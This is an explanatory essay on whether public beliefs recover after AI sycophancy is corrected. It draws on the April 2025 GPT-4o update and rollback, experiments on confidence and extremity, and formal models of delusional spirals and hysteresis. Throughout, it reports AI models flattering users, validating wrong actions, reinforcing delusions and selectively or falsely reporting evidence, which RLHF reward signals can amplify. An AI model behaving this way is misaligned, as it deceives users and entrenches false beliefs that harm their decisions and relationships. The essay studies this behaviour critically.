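# Would public beliefs recover if AI sycophancy were fixed?

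## What would it mean for a belief shift caused by flattering AI to be reversed?

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its user more than the facts or good judgment warrant. People bring their political opinions, quarrels and plans to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are built on large language models, and a chatbot that agrees too readily can leave them surer of what they already thought. A company can retrain or replace such a model, but whether its past users' beliefs would then return to where they would otherwise have been depends partly on what counts as returning.

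Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count a reply as sycophantic only if it validates something that called for correction, qualification or resistance, so agreement alone is not sycophancy. A reply can be sycophantic without saying anything false. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm a user's actions or self-image. For example, when a user writes that they think they did something wrong and the model answers that their behaviour made sense, the reply contradicts the user's words but still tells them what they hoped to hear.

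Sycophancy comes partly from training on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict those preferences, and the company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters favour answers that side with the user, the reward model can learn that bias and the training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made the chatbot more sycophantic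 on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

Raters favor agreeable answers less strongly than this account might suggest. In three collections of human ratings, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often widest when the user was right. They also found that sycophancy can arise during use. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A company that repaired its training data might therefore still have sycophancy left to fix.

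### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Fixing the model can nonetheless be quick. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the AI company OpenAI rolled out an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its formal evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous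 version, which took about 24 hours.

The company's first statement on the episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. It promised better training techniques, more guardrails, wider testing before release and more control for users over the chatbot's personality. All of this concerned how models would behave in future. Suppose that someone had asked the flattering version that weekend whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and had come away convinced. The rollback changed the answer that the next person would get. It did nothing about the conviction. No study followed these users, so nobody knows how many such convictions there were or how long they lasted. (OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o altogether, over protests from users who had grown attached to it.)

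A correction here means a change that makes deployed models stop being sycophantic. Past users would not learn from the correction alone that the model had misled them.

### Average, spread and confidence

A belief shift is a change in the average, the spread or the confidence of a population's beliefs, and one can change without the others. Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 0 to 100, half of them at 40 and half at 60. After each discusses it with a chatbot that takes their side, half are at 30 and half at 70. The average is still 50, but the gap between the two groups has doubled. If everyone instead kept their original rating but became surer of it, only confidence would have changed, and a poll that collected only ratings would miss it.

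Flattery can leave the average belief unchanged because it reinforces whichever view a user already holds. In the formal model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026), the sycophantic chatbot does not aim to convince a user that a claim is true or that it is false. In each round it picks whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced. Shapira and colleagues similarly describe the raters' bias as favouring whichever stance the user signals, so it can operate on both sides of a dispute. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives an everyday example in which a chatbot is likely to agree with a user who suggests that films are getting longer, and also with one who suggests that they are getting shorter.

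The average can still move. If 80 of the 100 people start at 60 and only 20 at 40, the same 10-point push outwards raises the average from 56 to 62, further to the majority's side. The average would also move if one side used chatbots more than the other, or was more influenced by flattery.

The spread of people's views and their confidence in them also need to be measured separately. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that brief political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people both more extreme and more certain. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than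 against it. The choices of people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up closer together than they did without a chatbot, by 0.22 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while confidence in having decided well rose by 0.12 to 0.14. The study measured choices, not beliefs, but it suggests that a population's beliefs could also converge while people become more certain of them.

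### The never-exposed baseline

A belief shift caused by flattering AI is reversed when people believe what they would have believed without the flattery. Their beliefs before they used the AI are the wrong standard, because those beliefs would have changed in the meantime anyway. Suppose a population's average confidence in a new drug is 60 out of 100 in January. People then use sycophantic chatbots for a year, during which a large trial finds that the drug does little. Without the chatbots, confidence would have fallen to 30. If confidence is 60 after the sycophancy is fixed, it matches the January level but is still 30 points higher than it would have been. If it is 30, the recovery is complete, even though a comparison with January would suggest lasting damage.

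The better standard is the never-exposed baseline, which is what the population would believe now if it had not used sycophantic AI. By this standard, a population can recover and still be wrong, if it would have been equally wrong without the AI.

Nobody can observe this baseline directly. Experimenters approximate it with a randomly chosen control group, but a comparison group is hard to find outside the laboratory. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, a figure that Conlon and Schwardmann cite. People who avoid chatbots may differ from those who use them, and they also talk to chatbot users.

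The definition also leaves open what people would have used instead of the flattering AI. In the same experiment, a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic left people's choices further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, but not detectably further apart than no chatbot at all. Anyone who says that beliefs have recovered therefore has to say which alternative they are using for comparison.

### Four things that could happen after a correction

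Confidence is the simplest example because flattery tends to raise it for everyone. Suppose people's average confidence in their own opinions would stay at 50 out of 100 without sycophantic AI, but flattery has raised it to 60 by the day of the correction. The numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | Day of correction | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt recovery | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
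| Slow recovery | 60 | 59 | 55 | 50 |
| Partial recovery | 60 | 57 | 54 | 54 |
| Hysteresis | 60 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

In prompt recovery, the extra confidence disappears as soon as the flattery stops. In slow recovery, the gap from the baseline halves every year and is almost gone after five. Partial recovery could happen if six in ten people returned fully to the baseline and the other four permanently kept their extra 10 points.

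Hysteresis is a system's dependence on its past, such that returning the cause to its old level does not return the effect to its old level. For example, a steel needle stroked with a magnet becomes magnetic and stays magnetic after the magnet is taken away. Demagnetizing it takes heat or a magnetic field in the opposite direction. A hot frying pan behaves differently. It stays hot for a while after the gas is turned off, and someone who touched it after a minute might think the heat was permanent. But the pan is cooling the whole time, and it will reach room temperature however hot it once was.

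Slow recovery alone is therefore not hysteresis, though the two are easy to confuse. In the table, both give a reading of 59 after one month, so researchers who stopped there could not tell them apart. They would need at least one later measurement to see whether the gap was still closing, and they might have to wait several years if it was closing slowly enough.

The line between partial recovery and hysteresis is less clear. Strictly, a remainder that never fades already fits the definition of hysteresis, because the cause has returned to its old level and the effect has not. The distinction is still useful because the two respond differently to further effort, such as a public campaign that makes people less sure of themselves. In the partial case, a campaign that lowers confidence by 4 points brings it from 54 to 50, where it stays. In the hysteresis case, the same campaign brings it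 from 59 to 55, but it climbs back to 59 as people reassure one another. A campaign that lowers it by 6 points brings it to 53, and it then falls to 50 without further effort. A tipping point lies somewhere between those two efforts. It is a level of some cause at which a small further change moves the system to a different stable state.

If a population stayed at 59 after the flattery was gone, the usual explanation would be feedback gain, which is how strongly a belief comes back to reinforce itself after passing through the chatbot or other people. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) defines the gain for a single user as the strength with which the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by the user's susceptibility to flattery. If the echo is zero, the gain is zero, however susceptible the user is. But friends and colleagues can also echo a belief,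 and correcting the chatbot doesn't change that part of the gain. Whether that part is ever strong enough to hold a whole population in place depends on conditions that theorists have to specify.

Lock-in is a stronger condition in which a belief or value stays dominant and ordinary counter-evidence no longer shifts it. A population could show hysteresis without lock-in if a modest campaign were enough to restore its earlier beliefs.

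### Three kinds of correction

OpenAI's rollback replaced a model with one that flattered less. That is enough if beliefs recover on their own once the extra flattery stops, whether quickly or slowly. But if the population has hysteresis, some of the shift would remain after its cause is gone, and reversing it would take more than a rollback.

A company could go further and deploy a model that actively disagrees with its users, which corresponds to a field in the opposite direction. Rathje and colleagues report that chatbots that challenged people's political views lowered both extremity and certainty. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) puts the fall in extremity at 2.28 percentage points relative to a control condition, compared with a rise of 2.68 points with the sycophantic chatbot. Different people had the two kinds of conversation, so these similar figures don't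 show that disagreement would reverse the effect of earlier flattery. Participants also regarded the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased, so people may not want to use them outside an experiment. And a model that disagrees with everyone has no way of stopping at the never-exposed baseline, so it would make people who had good reason to be confident less confident than they would have been on their own.

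The remaining possibility is to tell past users that the model misled them, rather than change how it behaves. In December 2025 a coalition of US Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies demanding, among other things, that they "notify users if they were exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs". Such a notice is the only one of these measures that reaches people who have stopped using the chatbot. It is also harder to write than a product recall, because a sycophantic model will have endorsed opposite conclusions for different users. In a general notice, a company can tell users that the source was unreliable but not which of their beliefs are false.

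Even a specific notice may not fully reverse the shift. Misinformation can measurably affect people's reasoning after they have read and accepted a correction of the claim (not of the model). Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The investor in the friend's restaurant might entirely accept that the chatbot was flattering them and still think the restaurant is a good idea, because they remember the chatbot's arguments.

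## How much has sycophantic AI been shown to change what people believe?

Most of the evidence on how sycophantic chatbots change beliefs comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot that sides with them or to an alternative, then question them as soon as the conversation ends. People who talk to the sycophantic chatbot usually come away surer of themselves. The measured effect ranges from slight to very large, and much of that variation comes from what the researchers chose as the alternative.

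### After one conversation

Some of the clearest effects concern quarrels. The version of Cheng and colleagues' study that *Science* published in March 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. (Across the 11 models tested, this happened in 51% of the cases that the forum had decided against the person asking.) Each participant read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum.

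In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse users' actions, about as often as leading commercial models do, or to disapprove of them. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends.

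| Experiment | People | Difference in feeling in the right | Difference in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label detectably changed these effects. The flattery also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in messages to the other person in the dispute. After the critical reply, 75% did so, compared with 50% after the flattering one.

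But these figures compare flattery with disapproval. In the live chat, the average rating was about 5.2 after the flattering chatbot and 4.2 after the critical one. If the average would have been 4.7 without any conversation, then flattery raised it by only half a point, criticism lowered it by the other half, and a correction would have half a point to undo. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition to settle this, and they found that people often took neutral replies as approval anyway. The live experiment also deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly to leave room for people's judgments to change. Its results may not apply well to a feud that has lasted ten years.

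*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments on politics by Rathje and colleagues that did have a comparison group. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm participants' views in one group and question them in another, and gave it no instructions for a third. The fourth, the comparison group, talked to it about owning cats and dogs. A second experiment, with 1,019 people and the newer GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

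Iyer reports that flattery made political attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than a control conversation did. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues found a difference of about 17% of the length of their scale. The two scales measure different things, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but it is unsurprising that the political effect looks smaller. Iyer's control was a chat about pets, which should not push anyone's view of gun control in either direction, and many Americans had settled that view long before the experiment.

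Even this small effect is in some doubt. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which the AI was told to strengthen people's stated views, weaken them, or talk about something other than politics. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, and the researchers found no sign of strengthening. Different topics can't fully explain why Rathje and colleagues found otherwise, since both studies included immigration. An AI told to strengthen a view may behave differently from one that affirms it, perhaps by raising arguments the person finds unconvincing. The small rise in confidence that Conlon and Schwardmann found for everyday decisions fits better with the results of Rathje and colleagues. Flattery therefore probably makes people modestly more certain of their political views, but this isn't settled.

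### Why one-sided evidence raises confidence

A sycophantic chatbot's praise may affect beliefs less than its one-sided choice of facts. Rathje and colleagues tested the two separately in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models. One version of the chatbot gave facts supporting the participant's side of the issue, and another validated the participant without giving any facts. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the rise in extremity and certainty, while the validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A company that removed only the compliments, which are easier to notice, would probably leave most of the effect on beliefs in place.

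A study of spoken conversations provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most of them then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. When the chatbot had no instructions to take a side, 98% of the conversations were sycophantic by the researchers' criteria. Yet these participants moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" compared with the control group, and those who had started on the other side moved more. Sycophancy alone would have pushed the two sides apart. GPT-4o seems to have had its own leaning on this topic, which correcting sycophancy wouldn't necessarily remove.

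Frantzi and colleagues also found no association between sycophancy and opinion change, although people rated sycophantic conversations as more persuasive. This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect, because only about one in ten conversations was free of it and the researchers did not assign it at random. The estimate is also so imprecise that an effect of 0.4 points in either direction, as large as the shift produced by GPT-4o's own leaning, would fit the data.

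Batista and Griffiths explain how selective evidence can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly and has no wish to be flattered. They use a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, in which a player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. In this version the rule is that all three numbers are even, but a player might well guess a narrower one, such as "even numbers that go up by two". If the chatbot then offers 8-10-12 as another example, the player learns nothing about which rule is right, because the example fits both.

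The example 8-10-12 will still look like evidence for the narrow rule to a player who assumes that the chatbot chose it without regard to the guess. To use invented numbers, suppose the narrow rule allows 10 sequences, the broad rule allows those 10 and 90 others, and the player starts out thinking the two rules equally likely. An example drawn at random has a 1 in 10 chance of being 8-10-12 under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, the player should now think the narrow rule ten times as likely as the broad one, a probability of about 91%. A second example of the same kind raises it to about 99%.

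But a chatbot that picks examples to suit the guess would have produced both of them whichever rule was true. If it had picked at random among examples that fit the true rule, the first one would have been something like 14-2-8 nine times out of ten, and the player would have had to give up the narrow guess at once.

Now suppose 100 players start with this same even split, and half tell the chatbot the narrow guess and half the broad one. The first 50 see an example of the narrow rule and become 91% sure of it. The other 50 see an example of the broad rule. For 45 of them, it is a sequence the narrow rule forbids, so their belief in the narrow rule drops to zero. The remaining 5 happen to see a sequence that fits both rules, so they also become 91% sure of the narrow rule. The average belief in the narrow rule across all 100 players is still 50%, although every player has become much more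 certain.

Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general, as long as people voice each hypothesis as often as their own beliefs make it probable. If *h* is any hypothesis, *d*₀ the original evidence and *d*₁ the chatbot's example, then

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

The left side is the average belief in *h* after the example, and the right side is the belief before it. They are equal because the chatbot produces each example exactly as often as the players, given their own uncertainty, expect to see it. The pattern of examples across the population does not depend on the truth, so the population cannot learn from them.

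Batista and Griffiths had 557 participants play three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence from first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |
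| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a preset list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm whatever the player thought. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to be enthusiastic and make players feel intelligent, but was given no instructions about examples. In that group, 11.8% of players found the rule, which was no worse than players with the ordinary chatbot did.

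Players who used the ordinary chatbot finished only 5 points more confident than they began, while players who saw random examples lost 57 points. Most of those who lost confidence were right to, because their guesses were wrong. The chatbot did harm mainly by keeping players confident when their confidence should have fallen. It left them about 62 points more confident than they would have been after seeing unbiased evidence.

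The larger figure may be biased, because 16% of players in the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, and the missing players may have differed from the rest. Outside an experiment, few people can turn to randomly chosen evidence instead of a chatbot. People also have little invested in a number puzzle, so they might give up a wrong guess about one far more easily than a political conviction.

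### Over months of ordinary use

Participants in an experiment discuss the topic researchers set, but someone using a chatbot at home can go weeks without mentioning economic policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this difference matters by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

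Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, since a chatbot can't make its users sit through a political argument.

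This result is a reason for caution about multiplying the effect of one laboratory conversation by the number of conversations people have in a year. But it is only indirect evidence about flattery. The covert chatbot argued against its users, while a sycophantic one takes their side, which people tend to enjoy and may seek out. The experiment also concerned a single policy chosen by the researchers, whereas sycophancy can affect any subject a user raises. Someone in a bitter dispute with their sister may bring it up every evening, so their exposure would be frequent. Finally, the experiment measured attitudes to the policy, and flattery could leave those unchanged while making people more certain of them.

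One early study looked for effects on users in real conversations, all of them from before 2025. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analysed WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year, through a website that gave access to the models. They suspected that chatbots learn people's views from data and then feed them back, so that the range of ideas in circulation narrows. (Their mathematical model of this loop concerns whether a population can become stuck in a false belief.)

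To measure the range of ideas, they used software to extract the concepts in users' messages and arrange them in a tree, from general to specific. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. Their main diversity score depends on how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts tend to be. It ranges from 0, if all the concepts are identical, to 1, if they are all unrelated.

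Qiu and colleagues then looked at the dates on which the website switched to a new version of a model, which OpenAI had trained on more recent human data. Gradual changes in the site's users or in the news shouldn't suddenly bend the trend on exactly those dates. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. The result for the second GPT-3.5 switch is doubtful because it depended on the measure, and one alternative measure showed an upward turn. Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

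Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and they had not ruled out every other explanation for the drops. Even if the updates did cause them, sycophancy may not be the reason, because the researchers did not measure whether the newer versions flattered users more. They counted the concepts that people typed, and a person can write to a chatbot about fewer subjects without changing their mind about any of them. A chatbot that agreed with everyone would also tend to preserve or widen differences of opinion, so a narrowing range of ideas looks more like the effect of a model that gives everybody similar answers. The study shows that researchers can look for effects on a whole population in ordinary chat records, but it doesn't yet show that flattery has had such an effect.

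The experiments show that a chatbot that takes a person's side can leave them surer that they are right, at least when researchers ask straight away. No one has measured what several years of this do to a population, and it can't be worked out from the single-session results. Suppose a person has one flattering conversation about politics every week, and each makes their attitude 2.68 points more extreme. If the effects never faded, they would add up to 139 points after a year, which is more than a 100-point scale allows. If each effect wore off within the week, the person would never be more than 2.68 points from where they would otherwise have been. An experiment that ends with the conversation would give the same result in both cases.

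## In theory, does one person's belief recover when the chatbot stops agreeing?

Whether the effects of flattery fade or accumulate between conversations depends on what sustains a belief. Two mathematical models of a single user start from opposite assumptions about this. In the first, a belief stays the same until new evidence arrives, while in the second, it fades unless something keeps reinforcing it.

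### A user who reasons perfectly

Chandra and colleagues model a user who is undecided between two claims, one true and one false. In each round, the user voices support for one claim, choosing each with the probability they currently assign to it. The chatbot sees several pieces of data that the user can't see, and gives the user a report on one of them. In a fixed share of rounds, called the sycophancy rate, it gives the report that most strengthens the opinion the user just voiced, even if it has to make that report up. In the other rounds, it picks a piece of data at random and reports it truthfully. The user then updates their belief using Bayes' rule, treating every report as impartial.

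The user's first opinion is little better than chance, but the chatbot's support makes them more likely to repeat it, which brings more support. Chandra and colleagues call it a delusional spiral if the user becomes nearly certain of the false claim. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model and found that a trusting user spiralled about 45% of the time at a high sycophancy rate. Most of the other users happened to guess right early on, and the chatbot's agreement led them to believe the truth.

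Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, the chatbot could report only true data. Spirals became rarer, but at a sycophancy rate of 10% they were still detectably more common than with an impartial chatbot, because a one-sided selection of true facts can still mislead.

The other remedy was to warn the user, who then had to work out how sycophantic the chatbot was as well as which claim was true. This also helped, especially against the most sycophantic chatbots. When a chatbot nearly always agrees, the user can tell and discounts what it says, so their belief stays near 50%. Warned users spiralled clearly more often than users of an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%, and spirals became less common from 60% upwards. In this model, a company that cut its chatbot's sycophancy rate from 90% to 50% could therefore make warned users more likely to spiral. Combining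 the two remedies didn't eliminate the problem either, because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

The sycophancy rate stays fixed throughout each of these simulations, but we can calculate what a correction would do. Suppose that each piece of data points to the true claim 60% of the time, so that a report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 1.5. Twelve flattering reports in a row take a user from 50% to 99% confidence in the false claim. After the company corrects the chatbot, an average of six in every ten reports favour the truth and four favour the false claim, a net gain of two. The user will therefore need about 60 honest reports to get back to 50%.

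Recovery assumes that the person keeps asking the chatbot about the subject. Someone who is 99% sure may consider the matter settled and stop asking. Nothing in the model then lowers their confidence, because a perfect reasoner doesn't forget and has no reason to change their mind without new evidence.

### A conviction that fades unless something feeds it

Ghosh and colleagues assume instead that people drift back to a natural level of belief when left alone. Their model tracks a quantity *H*, the log-odds of the false view. If *p* is the probability that the user gives the false view, then *H* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Two rates describe the user's own tendencies: *r*₁ is the rate of drift towards the false view and *r*₂ the rate of drift away from it. The gain *a* is, as before, the chatbot's echo times the user's liking for flattery.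 Belief then changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − *r*₂ exp(*H*) + *r*₁ exp(−*H*) − *r*₂ + *r*₁.

The term *aH* is the effect of sycophancy. It pushes the user further in whichever direction they already lean, and is zero for someone at exactly 50%. The remaining terms pull the user back towards their natural level. That pull grows exponentially as *H* moves away from that level, so it eventually matches the push, and conviction settles short of certainty.

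If the user has no natural leaning, *r*₁ and *r*₂ have the same value, *r*. Close to 50%, exp(*H*) is roughly 1 + *H* and exp(−*H*) is roughly 1 − *H*, so the equation reduces to d*H*/d*t* ≈ (*a* − 2*r*)*H*. Any lean therefore shrinks away when *a* is below a threshold of 2*r*. Above that threshold, even a slight lean grows until it reaches one of two stable levels, one on each side of 50%.

For a user with *r*₁ = *r*₂ = 0.5, the threshold is 1. At a gain of 2, the push and the pull balance at *H* ≈ 2.18, where both are about 4.4 and the user is about 90% sure of the false view. If the user had started out leaning slightly the other way, they would have become 90% sure of the truth. A company now reduces its chatbot's echo. The figures below are calculated from the equation, not taken from the paper. Ghosh and colleagues don't tie their unit of time to days or months, so the last column assumes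 that, with no echo, the user's conviction would fall from 90% to 55% in one month.

| Gain after the correction | Where conviction settles | Time to fall from 90% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (no correction) | 90% | never |
| 1.5 | 84% | never |
| 1.2 | 74% | never |
| 1.1 | 68% | never |
| 1 | 50% | about 3 years |
| 0.9 | 50% | about 6 months |
| 0.5 | 50% | about 2 months |
| 0 | 50% | 1 month |

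Cutting the gain by 25% or even 40% leaves most of the false conviction in place, but cutting it by half eventually removes all of it. A company that reduced sycophancy in stages and checked its users' beliefs after the first stage might easily conclude that the damage was permanent, even though a larger cut would have reversed it.

It could make the same mistake just below the threshold, where recovery is complete but slow. The last part of the return to 50% has a time constant of 1/(2*r* − *a*), the time it takes the remaining gap to shrink to about 37% of its size. The time constant is 1 unit at a gain of 0, 10 units at 0.9 and 100 units at 0.99. At the threshold, the fall keeps slowing, and the user in the table would still be at 58% after a year.

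If the gain is zero, the equation has only one resting state, *H* = ln(*r*₁/*r*₂), which corresponds to a probability of *r*₁/(*r*₁ + *r*₂). The user would have been at the same point if they had never used the chatbot. So in this model a complete correction always undoes the shift, however strong the conviction was and however long the user held it. But this follows directly from the assumption that people drift back when left alone. Ghosh and colleagues did not estimate *r*₁, *r*₂ or *a* from data on real people, so the model doesn't show whether real people drift back.

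### How complete are real corrections?

Newer chatbots are less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but how much less depends on the measure. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and had other models write the next reply to each. A language model judged 35.5% of GPT-4o's replies sycophantic, compared with about 21% for the later GPT-5.4. The share it judged to endorse or encourage delusions fell further, from 50.3% to 15.6%.

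These two measures lead to opposite predictions for the user in the table. If the echo were proportional to the rate of sycophantic replies, a gain of 2 would fall to about 1.2, and the user would stay about 74% sure of the false view. If it were proportional to the rate of delusional replies, the gain would fall to about 0.6 and the user would recover. Nobody knows which measure the echo follows more closely, or whether it is proportional to either. Moore and colleagues chose conversations that had gone badly, so their percentages don't describe everyday use.

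*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) audited the ordinary ChatGPT interface by having another AI play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas over 20 turns. GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 on a combined measure of flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice, but GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4o encouraged delusions more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo did, so the gain can rise again from one model to the next.

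### When the user leans against the false view

Most people have some natural leaning, which makes their history matter more. For example, someone with *r*₁ = 0.4 and *r*₂ = 0.6 would, if left alone, be 40% sure of a false claim, such as that a colleague is trying to get them fired. At a gain of 2, the equation gives two stable levels of belief, 7% and 84%, with a tipping point at about 61%.

If this person starts talking to the chatbot at their natural 40%, it agrees with their doubts and they end up at 7%. If an ambiguous email has just raised their suspicion to 65%, the chatbot agrees with the suspicion and they end up at 84%. So two people with the same tendencies and the same chatbot can hold opposite beliefs for as long as the gain stays high, only because they started at different levels of suspicion.

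Reducing the gain gradually has little effect on the suspicious person at first. At a gain of 1.7, they are still 75% sure. Below about 1.68, the upper level no longer exists and their conviction collapses. At 1.6 it is 9%, because the chatbot, which still flatters, now reinforces their doubts. Turning the gain back up to 2 would not revive the suspicion. This is hysteresis, and it occurs only while some sycophancy remains. The person at 9% has not recovered, since they would be 40% sure if they had never been exposed. They would return to 40% only if the remaining sycophancy were removed.

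Outside evidence can also move someone from one level to the other. Ghosh and colleagues model it as a constant push against the false view, equal to the evidence's quality times the weight the user gives it. For the user with no natural leaning, this push must exceed 0.90 to dislodge the false belief at a gain of 2. Evidence that strong would lower a similar person's belief in the false view from 50% to 31% if they used no chatbot. At a gain of 1.5, the push must exceed 0.33, which would lower the belief of the person without a chatbot from 50% to 42%.

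A partial correction may help more than the table suggests. Reducing the gain from 2 to 1.5 lowers conviction by only six points, but it cuts the strength of the evidence needed to change the user's mind by almost two-thirds. The evidence has to continue until the user crosses the tipping point, or the chatbot's agreement pushes their conviction back up.

Recovery also depends on who picks the evidence. If the chatbot does, and it picks more favourable facts as the user grows surer, the evidence term adds to the gain instead of opposing the belief. Removing only the praise could then leave a gain of 1.5, enough to hold the user at 84%.

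### What could sustain the belief after a complete correction

Even if the chatbot's echo falls to zero, the person's belief recovers fully only if the flattery left *r*₁ and *r*₂ unchanged. If a year of flattery made someone less inclined to question themselves, so that *r*₂ fell from 0.5 to 0.4, their natural level would rise from 50% to 56% and stay there.

The most relevant test so far is somewhat reassuring. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, which is probably the study's closest measure to *r*₂. People's certainty after each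 conversation also didn't build up over the three weeks. But they could discuss a different topic each time, so certainty might still build up in a single belief that someone discusses repeatedly.

Other results from the experiment are less reassuring. People who had used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. They also had a weaker preference for taking personal problems to friends and family over the chatbot. Friends often talk people out of bad ideas, so a lasting change of this kind could lower *r*₂ without making anyone less humble. People also felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went on. If that means they were coming to like flattery more, it would undermine a partial correction. For example, halving the echo would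 reduce a gain of 2 to the threshold of 1, but a 20% increase in the user's liking for flattery would raise it back to 1.2.

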